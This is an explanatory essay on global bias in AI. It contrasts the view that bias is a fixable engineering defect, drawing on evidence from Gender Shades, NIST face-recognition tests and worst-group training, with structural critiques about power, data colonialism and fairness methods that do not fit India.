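# Global bias in AI: system defect or structural problem, and the effect of Western-centred testing

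## How AI models are trained and tested, and what bias means

Global bias in artificial intelligence (AI) means that AI systems tend to work less well, and sometimes do more harm, for people whose languages, regions and ways of life are scarce in the data that developers use to build and test them. The best-known systems are chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They run on large language models, programs that produce text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, current systems still underperform in languages that are less common in their training data. Many of these languages are spoken in the Global South, a loose label for most of Africa, Asia and Latin America. "The West" is an equally loose label for North America, Western Europe and similar rich countries, and there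 are large differences within both groups.

Researchers who hold the defect view see bias as a measurable fault in a system, which better data, training and testing can correct. Those who hold the structural view trace bias to unequal power over data, labour, money, standards and deployment, and therefore think that correcting individual systems is not enough.

### From web text to a finished model

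Developers build a language model in stages, and at each stage they make choices that can favour some people over others. They begin by gathering text, mostly from the web. A common source is Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that copies web pages and gives the copies away. Other groups turn its archive into ready-made training sets. Raw web text is full of spam and duplicates, so developers use quality filters, which are rules or small models, to select pages that are good enough to train on. If a filter's standard of good text comes from edited English prose, the filter will discard more of what other communities write.

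Software then splits the text into tokens, which are whole words or parts of words. It usually gives common strings their own token and breaks rare ones into several, so a sentence in a language with little web text tends to take more tokens than its English equivalent.

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of learning, the model guesses the next token in a stretch of text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right token likelier next time. The algorithm works to reduce the average error over all tokens, and that average is a weighted sum:

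total error = (English share × English error) + (Tamil share × Tamil error) + …

If English made up 41% of the tokens in a training collection and Tamil 0.049%, a given reduction in the English error would count about 840 times as much as the same reduction in the Tamil error. Developers can reduce this imbalance by repeating text in languages that have little of it, and a model carries some of what it learns in one language over to others. But if nobody intervenes, each language's share of the tokens still determines where training effort goes.

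A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers add preference tuning. Human raters, or models that imitate them, compare answers, and further training steers the chatbot towards the answers they prefer. The result depends on who the raters are, which languages they work in and what instructions they follow. Many raters live outside the West. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (Wilson, Mair and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 134 data workers in Kenya, 33 of whom reported checking user preferences.

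Companies also decide which languages receive this later work. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a test of grammar and translation in 30 languages, identifies ten that receive dedicated tuning and evaluation from every major developer. The ten include Arabic and Korean but not Czech or Indonesian, which both have larger shares of web text. A company's spending on a language can thus partly make up for a shortage of web text in it.

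Models are compared using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Developers consult benchmark scores when they choose between versions of a model and publish them when they release one, so the choice of questions influences what they work on. According to Burkert and colleagues, the most common way to design a multilingual test is to translate an English test of knowledge or reasoning. The translated test keeps its original subject matter, so a question about American contract law is still about American contract law in Swahili. A native test, by contrast, is written from the start in the language and for the setting it is meant to assess.

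### Web text and numbers of speakers

English alone accounts for nearly half of the world's web addresses, according to the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (August 2026), while languages of low- and middle-income countries are scarce online even where they have hundreds of millions of speakers. Mahler, Wang and Weber (2026) add in a longer World Bank study, *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence*, that English supplies a disproportionate share of the high-quality text used to train leading models.

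The table below lists nine of the languages for which Burkert and colleagues give both the number of speakers, including second-language speakers, and the share of pages in a 2026 crawl by Common Crawl. The last column shows each language's share of pages divided by its number of speakers, scaled so that English equals 1.

| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of pages (%) | Pages per speaker (English = 1) |
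|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,500 | 41.06 | 1 |
| German | 135 | 5.98 | 1.6 |
| Chinese (simplified) | 1,100 | 4.99 | 0.17 |
| Czech | 10 | 1.15 | 4.2 |
| Indonesian | 200 | 1.10 | 0.2 |
| Arabic | 370 | 0.65 | 0.06 |
| Tamil | 85 | 0.049 | 0.02 |
| Basque | 0.75 | 0.049 | 2.4 |
| Tagalog | 80 | 0.010 | 0.005 |

Tamil and Basque have the same share of the crawl, although Tamil has more than a hundred times as many speakers. English has by far the most pages, but Czech, Basque and German all have more pages per speaker, partly because so many people count as English speakers without writing much in it. The sharper divide is between the languages of richer and poorer populations. Internet access explains only part of this. The web in the Philippines is largely in English, so many Filipinos can be online while Tagalog stays rare. The figures probably exaggerate some gaps, since the software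 that identifies languages tends to miss pages in non-Latin scripts.

The English share of the web also depends on what one counts. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi, 2026) compares two measurements from July 2026. W3Techs, a company that surveys websites, put English at 49.6% of the sites whose language it could identify, and Common Crawl's figures put it at 40.6% of pages. Neither measurement counts tokens, the unit that matters in training. *English@Web-W3Techs Bias*, by OBDILCI, an observatory of languages on the internet, raises a stronger objection, that W3Techs takes too little account of multilingual sites. The observatory estimates that, with an average of about two languages per site, the English share would fall from 50% to around 25%.

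That correction applies to the web as a whole. The make-up of the crawl matters more for language models, and Common Crawl acknowledges that English is overrepresented in its crawl. In December 2024 it began inviting speakers of other languages to submit web addresses.

English is even more over-represented in the datasets that developers share than it is on the web. Wilson and colleagues found that English accounts for about 18% of the world's speakers and 42% of Common Crawl pages, but 57% of the volume of text datasets on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing AI models and data. Chinese, Arabic and Spanish remain substantially under-represented despite their many speakers.

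The number of finished models available for a language is only loosely related to how many people speak it. Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*, examined resources for 6,003 languages. Among languages with at least one model on Hugging Face, the number of speakers explained only about 30% of the variation in the number of models (both on a logarithmic scale). Breton, with some 200,000 speakers in France, has as many models as Igbo, which has about 31 million, mostly in Nigeria. These counts reflect where developers have put effort and don't measure how well the models work.

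### The six classes of Joshi and colleagues

Researchers call a language low-resource when it has little digital text, speech or labelled data, however many people speak it. Labelled data consists of examples to which people have added the right answer, such as a sentence with its grammatical parts marked. Many later studies refine the low-resource label with a scheme from Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020), in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion in the NLP World* (NLP stands for natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language). They plotted nearly 2,500 languages by the amount of unlabelled text and labelled data in each, and found six clusters. They used the number of Wikipedia pages in a language as a proxy for unlabelled text, and counted the datasets in two professional catalogues to measure labelled data.

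| Class | Name | Examples | Languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Left-Behinds | Dahalo, Warlpiri | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | Scraping-Bys | Bhojpuri, Cherokee, Fijian | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | Hopefuls | Zulu, Lao, Irish | 19 | 300 million |
| 3 | Rising Stars | Indonesian, Ukrainian, Hebrew | 28 | 1.1 billion |
| 4 | Underdogs | Russian, Vietnamese, Korean | 18 | 1.6 billion |
| 5 | Winners | English, Spanish, Japanese | 7 | 2.5 billion |

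The two axes matter because pretraining uses unlabelled text. Pretraining therefore helped the Rising Stars, which had plenty of web text but few labelled datasets. It did almost nothing for the Left-Behinds, which had neither, and Joshi and colleagues thought it would probably be impossible to bring those languages into the digital world. The speaker counts also explain much about commercial priorities. The 25 languages in the top two classes reach about 4.1 billion speakers, while a developer would have to support more than 2,400 further languages to reach the 2 billion in the bottom two.

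The scheme describes the situation in 2020, and it counts each labelled dataset as one unit whatever its size. A single rank can also hide what a language lacks. Mortazavi and colleagues point out that Persian is often labelled low-resource, yet one Persian collection alone holds 72.9 billion tokens. Persian is instead short of labelled data for specialist fields, data on users' preferences, and data in varieties other than standard Iranian Persian. The remedy depends on the shortage. Missing text has to be collected, a missing test requires expert annotation, and a dataset that nobody can legally use needs a licence. Partly for such reasons, the classes work best as a rough guide. Common Crawl describes a 2026 proposal, the Resource Abundance Notation, that would state how much data each language has in a standard form.

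### Three things that people call bias

A performance gap is the difference in a model's score between two groups, languages or regions on comparable tasks. Joshi and colleagues cite a 2019 system that had to match English sentences with their translations. It failed in 60.7% of cases for Amharic and 7.8% for Arabic, although both languages belong to the same family. That system is long out of date, but performance is still linked to data. In August 2026, Burkert and colleagues found a correlation of 0.86 between the quality of current models' translations and the logarithm of a language's share of Common Crawl.

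Representational harm means demeaning, stereotyping or erasing a group, as distinct from denying it a service or resource. *Stereotyped by Silence*, a study that Common Crawl summarises, documented how language models erase the languages of Northeast India, which are nearly absent from web-scale training data. A student from the region might ask in English which languages people speak there and get a fluent answer that omits her own. She would have received the service she asked for, and the answer would pass a test of English fluency.

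Unequal outcomes arise when people use a system to make or inform decisions. In the 1980s, for example, St George's Hospital Medical School in London screened applicants with a computer program modelled on past admissions decisions. The program marked down women and people with foreign-sounding names, and as many as 60 applicants a year may have lost their chance of a place as a result. It succeeded at reproducing the earlier decisions, so a good test score cannot by itself rule out an unfair result. Conversely, a large performance gap may affect no one's prospects if nobody relies on the system for anything important.

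### How an average hides a failure

Performance gaps are the easiest of these to measure, but a benchmark's overall score can hide them. For example, a test might have 90 questions in English and 10 in Yoruba, a language with tens of millions of speakers, mainly in Nigeria. A model that answers 90% of the English questions and 50% of the Yoruba ones correctly gets 81 right in English and 5 in Yoruba, for a total of 86%. Anyone who sees only the total will miss the gap, because 86% is close to the model's English score. The total would still be 81% if the model got every Yoruba question wrong.

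Weighting the two languages equally instead gives an average of 70%. This figure better reflects how the model does across languages, but it also does not show the 50% score. Choosing the weights means judging whose results should count for how much, and test designers make that judgement even when they simply use whatever questions are available.

The weights also affect how much a developer gains from an improvement. Raising the English score from 90% to 95% lifts the total from 86% to 90.5%. For the same gain, the developer would have to raise the Yoruba score from 50% to 95%. The weights distort rankings too. A rival model that answered 85% of the questions correctly in both languages would score 85% overall and rank second.

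Burkert and colleagues observe that most multilingual benchmarks publish a single aggregate of this kind, whereas they report a separate score for each of their 30 languages. Separate scores solve the averaging problem only for languages that are in the test. They included only languages with a settled written standard, so that questions about grammar would have clear right answers, and they acknowledge that this rule favours languages with institutional support. Kurdish did not qualify because it has two competing standards and two writing systems, so the benchmark has no Kurdish score.

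## The case that bias is a defect engineers can measure and fix

People who hold the defect view would treat bias in AI the way software companies treat bugs. On this view, if a system fails one group more often than another, a suitable test can measure the gap. Engineers can then find the cause, such as a shortage of training examples, fix it, and repeat the test to see whether the gap has closed. People can hold this view and still think bias is serious. Part of its appeal is speed, since a repair can reach everyone who uses a system within months.

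### Gender Shades and the re-audit

The best-known example concerns software that guesses from a photograph whether a person is male or female. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial products, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Existing test sets could hardly reveal a gap in accuracy between skin colours. For example, darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of the people in a test set that the US government released in 2015 and intended to be geographically diverse.

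The two researchers therefore built their own test from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose countries with many women in parliament and populations towards opposite ends of the range of skin colour. A dermatologist assigned each face to one of the six skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. The researchers then grouped the six types into lighter and darker skin.

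Judged by their overall scores, the products seemed usable, with 87.9% to 93.7% of answers correct. The breakdown by group looked very different:

| Error rate in 2017 (%) | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

Image quality did not fully explain this, although the African portraits tended to have lower resolution and more varied poses. Buolamwini and Gebru checked by looking at South Africa alone, whose parliament had sharp, consistent portraits of both lighter- and darker-skinned members. There, Microsoft misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women and nobody else. Buolamwini and Gebru added that skin colour might not be the whole cause either, since it could be correlated with face shapes or ways of presenting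 gender that were rare in the training data. They could not investigate further because none of the companies described its training data.

The companies received the results in December 2017, and all three released new versions within about six months. Microsoft announced in June 2018 that it had expanded its training and test data, begun collecting more data with attention to skin tone, gender and age, and improved the classifier itself. Ece Kamar, a Microsoft researcher, described this work as mainly a technical challenge and distinguished it from the harder problem of systems that reproduce bias because the society that supplied their data is biased.

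*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The gap between the best- and worst-served groups had shrunk from 20.8 points to 1.5 at Microsoft, from about 34 to 3.6 at Face++, and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. Overall error had fallen too. Raji and Buolamwini also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out. Amazon's misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's 22.5%, while neither misclassified any lighter-skinned men.

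That contrast is good evidence, but not proof, that measuring a gap in public helps to close it, because nobody knows how Amazon and Kairos would have scored in 2017. The size of the improvement is also less certain than it looks, because *Gender Shades* described its test in enough detail that a company could rebuild it and tune a product to those particular faces. IBM ran its own replica and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, counting only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident. The re-audit found an error rate of 17.0%.

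### What the NIST tests show

Face recognition software checks whether two photographs show the same person, which is a different task from guessing someone's gender. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests it on a much larger scale. The software gives each pair of photographs a similarity score and reports a match if the score passes a threshold. A false negative is a failure to match two pictures of one person, and a false positive is a match between two different people. NIST explained in 2019 that someone whose phone fails to recognise them can usually try again, but a false positive in a database search puts the wrong person on a list for further scrutiny. By March 2026 there were at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States after such mistakes, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the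 Limits of Technical Fixes*.

NIST's 2019 study tested 189 algorithms on 18.27 million images and found that false positives differed between groups much more than false negatives did. These differences were common but not universal. In one-to-one matching, many algorithms produced 10 to 100 times as many false positives for Asian and African-American faces as for white ones, though the most accurate algorithms did far better. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* cites six suppliers whose search algorithms showed no detectable difference in false positives. The association represents companies that sell the technology, but its inference is sound as far as it goes: if some products lack the gap, the gap cannot be inherent in face recognition.

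NIST also links each kind of error to a cause, as the defect view requires. According to *FRTE Demographics*, a NIST web page on its current tests, false negatives depend heavily on the photograph. A camera may underexpose dark skin, or point at the wrong angle for a very tall person. False positives occur even with excellent photographs. They become more frequent for a group when the software gives pairs of strangers from that group higher similarity scores, which can happen if the training data contain too few of its members. Better lighting would therefore help with false negatives but do little for false positives. NIST slides from 2022 describe an algorithm whose threshold allowed one false positive per 1,000 searches for men aged 30 to 45, but nearly nine per 1,000 for women of that age.

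Progress since 2019 has been real but incomplete. NIST's 2022 results showed smaller gaps as developers worked on them (Biometric Update, *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*). In a separate NIST test of software that estimates people's ages, both average errors and the differences between groups were falling among the newest entries in May 2026 (Biometric Update, *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*). *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that in the September 2026 results for one-to-one face recognition, new products had moved to the top of the rankings but differences between groups persisted, so competition over accuracy has evidently not been enough to remove them.

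The size of a gap between groups also depends on how it is measured. Suppose that product A wrongly matches 1 in 100,000 pairs of strangers from one group and 10 in 100,000 from another, while product B wrongly matches 20 and 40. The ratio between the groups is 10 for A and 2 for B, so B looks fairer. The difference is 9 for A and 20 for B, so A looks fairer, and A also makes fewer false matches in both groups. NIST publishes several such measures side by side. Sanon (2026), in *Certifying fairness in face recognition*, describes research by the testing company Fime and academic partners, which concludes that no single measure can reliably assess demographic bias. *On the relationship between research parasites and fairness in machine learning* makes the broader point that formal definitions of fairness tend to exclude one another. Engineers can compute any of these measures, but people still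 have to decide which one matters for a given use.

### Three repair tools

The simplest method is to report results by group, as *Gender Shades* did. This requires a label for each person's group and enough people in each group. In a group of 20, one extra mistake raises the error rate by five percentage points.

Once developers know where the gap is, they can add data for the underrepresented group. If new data are expensive, they can upweight that group's existing examples, counting each one several times in training. In a collection where one photograph in ten shows a darker-skinned person, giving each of those photographs nine times the weight makes the two groups count equally. However, upweighting adds no new information, and a model may simply memorise the few upweighted examples.

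A more direct method changes what the training algorithm tries to achieve. Ordinary training minimises a weighted sum of errors, like the one given earlier for English and Tamil. If L₁ and L₂ are the average errors, or losses, for two groups, and p₁ and p₂ are their shares of the training data, it works to

minimise p₁L₁ + p₂L₂

Worst-group training ignores the shares and works to

minimise the larger of L₁ and L₂

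With more than two groups, it minimises the largest loss of any group. The table compares three imaginary models trained on data in which 90% of the faces are lighter-skinned.

| Model | Loss, lighter faces | Loss, darker faces | Average loss | Average with equal weights | Largest group loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 1.00 | **0.28** | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.40 | **0.50** |
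| C | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.55 | **0.35** | 0.60 |

Ordinary training selects model A, even though its loss on darker faces is five times its loss on lighter ones. Weighting the groups equally selects model C, which overcorrects and performs badly on lighter faces. Worst-group training selects model B, which has a lower loss on its worse-off group than A or C has on theirs.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, showed how to do worst-group training efficiently. Their algorithm keeps a weight for each group and raises it when that group's loss is high, so that the next adjustments to the model help that group most. They tested it on telling blond hair from dark in photographs of celebrities. Blond men made up only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images, and a model could do well on average by treating maleness as a sign of dark hair.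 The model classified 47.8% of the worst-scoring group correctly after ordinary training, 83.3% after upweighting and 88.9% after worst-group training. Average accuracy fell from 94.9% with ordinary training to 92.9% with worst-group training. On a language task, judging whether one sentence contradicts another, upweighting did slightly worse for the worst group than ordinary training, at 64.8% against 66.4%, while worst-group training reached 77.7%.

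Worst-group training can fail when a large neural network learns its training examples almost perfectly, including the rare ones, because every group's training loss is then close to zero and there is almost no error left to correct. When this happened on the celebrity photographs, worst-group training did no better than ordinary training, and both scored 41.1%. It worked only when the researchers limited how closely the network fitted the training data, by penalising large internal values or stopping the training early. Developers also have to know which groups to protect and label them in the training data beforehand.

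### Is it all in the data?

In June 2020 someone gave a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama to PULSE, a system that turns blurred faces into sharp ones, and it returned a white man's face. The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, collected the argument that followed on Twitter. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, wrote that "ML [machine learning] systems are biased when data is biased". He explained that PULSE relied on a network trained mainly on pictures of white people, and that the same system trained on a dataset from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, co-author of *Gender Shades* and by then co-leader of Google's ethical AI team, replied, "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias."

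Other researchers objected that models can amplify a slight bias in their data, and El Mahdi El Mhamdi objected that a different formula for error could produce different faces from the same data. LeCun suggested balancing the categories of examples during training, and Alex Rubinsteyn replied that this was itself an algorithmic choice. LeCun then said that the original remark had been about PULSE in particular, and listed five sources of societal bias: the data, the features a system uses, the model's architecture, the objective it optimises and the way people deploy it. LeCun still thought data was the main source in modern systems, because they learn their own features from raw inputs, which leaves engineers less room to build bias in by hand.

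The two sides ended up closer on the technical question than the tone of their exchange suggests. The evidence from PULSE partly supports LeCun. Its creators also blamed unbalanced data, but after they trained it on a more diverse collection, its accuracy with respect to race still ranged from 79% to 90%, according to *Image Resolution in Black and White*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Gebru also complained that the field did not listen to researchers from marginalised communities. That complaint belongs to the structural view, because changing a dataset or a loss formula would not address it.

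In *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias is a Data Problem"* (2021), Sara Hooker argued against the belief that a model merely reflects the bias in its data. Real-world data are messy, and developers cannot foresee every feature that will cause trouble, so cleaning the data will never be enough. Hooker therefore urged developers to also examine design choices, such as how long they train a model and whether they use differential privacy. Differential privacy limits what a model can reveal about any one person in its training data by reducing the influence of individual examples. This tends to hurt small groups most, because the model has few examples of them to learn from.

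An experiment by Sagawa and colleagues shows how much such choices can matter. They trained a network to tell waterbirds from landbirds, using the same images each time. Most waterbirds appeared against water and most landbirds against land. With ordinary training, the network got 60.0% of the worst-scoring group right. Stopping that training early lowered this figure to 6.7%, although average accuracy fell only from 97.3% to 93.8%. Combining early stopping with worst-group training raised accuracy on the worst-scoring group to 86.0%.

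Hooker's argument is consistent with the view that bias is a defect, and it gives engineers more ways to address it. Hooker also points out that some design changes are cheaper than collecting data from everyone a system might fail.

If the defect view is right, performance gaps should shrink as data, models and tests improve, and they should shrink fastest for groups whose results are published. The same should hold for languages, which researchers can check by comparing successive generations of models. It would count heavily against the view if a gap stayed as wide while average scores rose, even though developers had tried to fix it. So would a gap that closed on the published test but remained for people the test leaves out.

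## The case that bias comes from who builds, owns and governs AI

On the structural view, the repairs that followed *Gender Shades* improved the software but did not change who decided what to build or whom to use it on. *The Seductive Diversion of ‘Solving’ Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Powles and Nissenbaum, 2018) gives the example of face recognition software that works badly on women of colour because few of them appear in the training data or among the designers. Adding their faces to the data makes the software more accurate, but it also makes these women easier to monitor. Powles and Nissenbaum argued that treating bias as a computing problem hides its social causes and distracts people from asking whether anyone should build such systems at all. According to *Is solving bias in artificial intelligence distracting us from the real issues*, a summary by the language-services company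 cApStAn, they wanted accountability mechanisms outside the companies and the power to stop harmful systems.

In the United States, measuring bias in face recognition helped people to ask whether to use the systems at all, which partly contradicts the charge that such measurement is a distraction. Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues (2021), in *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond*, note that demonstrations of unfairness, together with organised pressure, led to bans and moratoria there. This depended on freedom of information laws, a critical press and companies that responded to complaints, and Sambasivan and colleagues doubt that much of the world can count on these.

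### Fairness in the software and fairness in the court

Programmers use the term abstraction for treating a component as a box with inputs and outputs and ignoring what surrounds it. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argued in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* that fairness researchers had drawn the box too tightly around the model and its data. In their view, fairness is a property of a whole institution, such as a court or an employer's hiring process, rather than of software alone.

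Their main example is software that many US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will miss a hearing. A judge sees the estimate and decides whether to release the defendant, set bail or order detention. Suppose the software rates 30% of defendants in each of two groups as high-risk, and so passes a test of equal treatment. If the judge detains everyone with that rating in one group but releases a third of them in the other, 30% of the first group and 20% of the second go to jail, even though the software still passes its test.

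Selbst and colleagues call this mistake the framing trap and describe four more. One is the portability trap, which means reusing a tool where its assumptions no longer hold. They cite the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich, who studied French generators and light bulbs that failed in West Africa. The engineers had not considered how villages would share a generator or pay for electricity.

In the formalism trap, a formula replaces an idea that people still argue about. US regulators, for instance, look more closely at a hiring test if one group's pass rate is below 80% of another's. Some researchers turned that threshold into a definition of discrimination, but in law it is only a first step. The employer can reply that the job requires the test, and the applicant can then show that a less discriminatory one would have worked as well.

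Developers fall into the ripple effect trap when they overlook how software changes the institution that adopts it. A judge who sees a score for dangerousness every day may start to give less weight to rehabilitation, which has no score. Finally, developers fall into the solutionism trap when they never ask whether the problem needs software. A court could release everyone charged with a non-violent offence and have much less use for risk scores.

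Selbst and colleagues did not measure how often any of this happens. Someone who holds the defect view could also answer the bail example by widening the boundary of the system and measuring detention rates instead of risk ratings. Selbst and colleagues give engineers much the same advice, which is to include at least one social element, such as the judge, in whatever they model. The two views still differ over who decides where that boundary lies.

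### Colonial history and present ownership

In *Decolonial AI* (2020), Mohamed, Png and Isaac, two of whom worked at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, use history to explain today's inequalities. They borrow the term "coloniality" for patterns of power that outlast colonial rule, and look for them in five places: decision-making software, low-paid data labelling, product testing on distant populations, international rule-making and development projects.

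The clearest mechanism is ethics dumping, in which a company that faces strict rules at home tests a risky system in a country with weaker ones. According to Mohamed and colleagues, the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica tested its tools in the Nigerian election of 2015 and the Kenyan election of 2017, intending to use them later in the United States and Britain. It chose the two countries partly for their weak data protection laws. The timing supports this account better for Nigeria than for Kenya, which voted after the US election of 2016.

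Critics complain that rich countries write standards that other countries must then follow. At the 2019 G20 summit, India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign a declaration on international data flows because they thought it ignored their priorities.

Couldry and Mejias (2019), in *Making data colonialism liveable*, use the term "data colonialism" for the large-scale conversion of social life into data from which companies profit. They acknowledge that its methods and intensity differ from those of historical colonialism, but argue that the purpose is still to acquire resources and extract value from them.

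*Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (Birhane, 2020) applies similar ideas to particular companies. In 2016 Facebook announced that it was mapping the population of most of Africa from satellite images. Birhane argues that it thereby gave itself authority over what counts as knowledge about the continent. Two leading lending apps in Kenya, Branch and Tala, operated from California and judged borrowers by data from their phones. Birhane also cites an estimate that Nigeria imports 90% of the software it uses, and argues that such imports hold back local products. Foreign ownership extends to the physical network. According to the Mozilla Foundation article *New research proposed undersea cables in Africa exemplify digital colonialism*, Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, can own the infrastructure that carries up to 95% of Africa's internet traffic.

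These facts are evidence of dependence and of where profits go, not of bias. A lending app could judge every group of Kenyans equally well and still send its profits abroad. Two of Birhane's other examples bear more directly on whether repair is enough. Kenya planned a national biometric identity system that required documents which some ethnic and religious minorities have long struggled to obtain. A more accurate fingerprint reader would not help someone who cannot enrol. Birhane also cites research which found that mammograms, though successful in rich countries, do not effectively reduce breast cancer deaths in sub-Saharan Africa. Patients there tend to be younger, arrive with advanced disease and have few treatment options. Software that read mammograms perfectly would not change those conditions.

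### What American fairness methods miss in India

Sambasivan and colleagues, who worked at Google Research, examined India in much more detail. They interviewed 36 people who had spent 10 to 30 years working with marginalised communities or on social justice, including 11 computer scientists, nine activists and six specialists in law and public policy. Twenty-four of the 36 lived in India. The researchers also analysed news reports, policy documents and earlier studies. They found that only one of the 138 papers from 2019 and 2020 at the field's main conference on fairness dealt in depth with a non-Western setting.

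A fairness test compares groups, and American research mostly compares people by race and gender. In India, religion also matters, as does caste, an inherited, ranked social identity. Dalits, whom the caste system ranks lowest, make up about 17% of the population, and Adivasis, who are Indigenous peoples, about 8%. Software that isn't given people's caste can still infer it from their surnames, occupations or language.

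Auditing AI for bias is harder in India. Auditors have no large public dataset of Indian names, a single postal code often covers both slums and expensive houses, and skin colour indicates social group less reliably than it indicates race in the United States. An audit by skin type, like *Gender Shades*, might find no gap in a product that fails one caste far more often than another.

Data are also missing for social reasons. About half of Indians had no internet access at the time, mainly women, rural people and Adivasis. Internet access has spread since, but that does not correct the many records that describe the wrong person. Women often borrow phones, and men answer household surveys for female relatives. One interviewee had studied women who expected credit software to be biased against women, so they took out loans in male relatives' names and repaid the loans themselves. The records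 then credit men with repayments that women made. Retraining the software on those records will reproduce the bias, however many records the lender collects.

Some attempts to fix bias go wrong for similar reasons. One company adapted a Western face recognition model for police in eight Indian states by retraining it on photographs of Indian film stars. Adding local data is the standard remedy, but Indian film stars are overwhelmingly fair-skinned. Interviewees also worried about apps that rate neighbourhood safety. Middle-class users supplied most of the reports and tended to mark Dalit, Muslim and slum areas as unsafe, which could lead to heavier policing there.

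Even with perfect data, American fairness formulas can conflict with Indian ideas of justice. One popular formula, equal opportunity, requires that qualified applicants from every group have the same chance of selection. Imagine 100 college places and 500 qualified applicants, of whom 475 belong to privileged groups and 25 are Dalits. Under equal opportunity, each applicant has a 20% chance, so about five places go to Dalits. India's constitution provides for quotas, known as reservations, to repair centuries of subordination. A 15% quota would give Dalits 15 places, or a 60% chance each, which would violate equal opportunity. Nearly all the interviewees brought up reservations as a way to make algorithms fair in India.

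People also need a way to complain when software fails them. One interviewee described a blind passenger who wanted to pay for a ride electronically. The driver insisted on cash and left, and the passenger could not report it. When welfare offices automate decisions, they may remove the local officials who used to sort out mistakes. Another interviewee said that when people's payments stop, "communities don't even know what has gone wrong".

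Some systems do harm even when they work as intended. The cities of Panchkula and Nagpur gave sanitation workers, many of them Dalits, tracking devices with cameras and microphones. Some women avoided using the toilet because they feared the camera would record them. These women needed the power to refuse the device, and making it more accurate would not have helped them.

The study relied on what its interviewees had seen and concluded over long careers, and it did not measure error rates by caste. The interviews were in English, mostly with experts who did not belong to the poorer communities they described. The study is therefore better evidence of how standard methods can fail than of how often they do. Its argument also depends less on geography than its title suggests, since several interviewees blamed Indian engineers from privileged castes as much as foreign companies.

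### Three claims that need separate evidence

Writers on both sides often fail to distinguish three claims: that unequal power causes bias, that technical fixes are not enough to correct it, and that nothing can correct it. The table shows the main authors' positions.

| | Does unequal power cause bias? | Is technical repair insufficient? | Is bias impossible to correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohamed and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
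| Birhane | Yes | Yes | No |
| Couldry and Mejias | Indirectly; their subject is extraction | Yes, it takes new law | No |
| Selbst and colleagues | Partly; powerful groups influence which definition of fairness wins | Yes, their main claim | No |
| Powles and Nissenbaum | Yes, bias is a social problem | Yes | Not quite; technology cannot fully solve it |
| Sambasivan and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |

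Testing the first claim requires comparing cases where power differs but the amount of data does not. Languages offer a possible test. Arabic has a smaller share of web text than Indonesian, but AI companies such as Cohere and Mistral have released models tuned for Arabic. If those models do better in Arabic than its share of web text would predict, that is evidence that companies' spending decisions affect performance.

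Power can also bias AI indirectly, by shaping the data available for training. The dominance of English on the Philippine web, for example, is partly a legacy of American colonial rule. A model may fail in Tagalog because it was trained on too little Tagalog text, and that colonial history helps explain why so little was available. The two explanations are compatible, but they suggest different remedies.

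To test the second claim, researchers must follow a system after its repair and check whether people fare better. The sanitation trackers and the Kenyan identity system show that some harms do not depend on accuracy, but they do not show that this is true of most harms. When a speech recogniser fails because it was trained on too few speakers of a dialect, adding recordings of that dialect may be enough to fix it.

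The third claim is by far the hardest to support, because it would take evidence that laws, changes of ownership and technical repair all fail. The *Gender Shades* re-audit already refutes its broadest form, since Microsoft nearly closed its gap on that test. None of the authors in the table defends the claim, though Leavy, O'Sullivan and Siapera (2020), in *Data, Power and Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, treat bias in training data as inevitable and ask whether it could serve social good. A later audit of ChatGPT, which describes a "silicon gaze", calls the model's bias intrinsic. Even if every dataset reflects some point of view, gaps in performance are not necessarily permanent.

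### Can the theory be wrong?

Critics can fairly ask what result would count against the structural view. On this view, a company that leaves Kenyans out of its data is excluding them, but collecting their data counts as extraction. Failing to build software that recognises them is neglect, yet software that recognises them well can be used to monitor them. All of these can be real harms, but finding them cannot confirm a theory that predicts harm whatever a company does.

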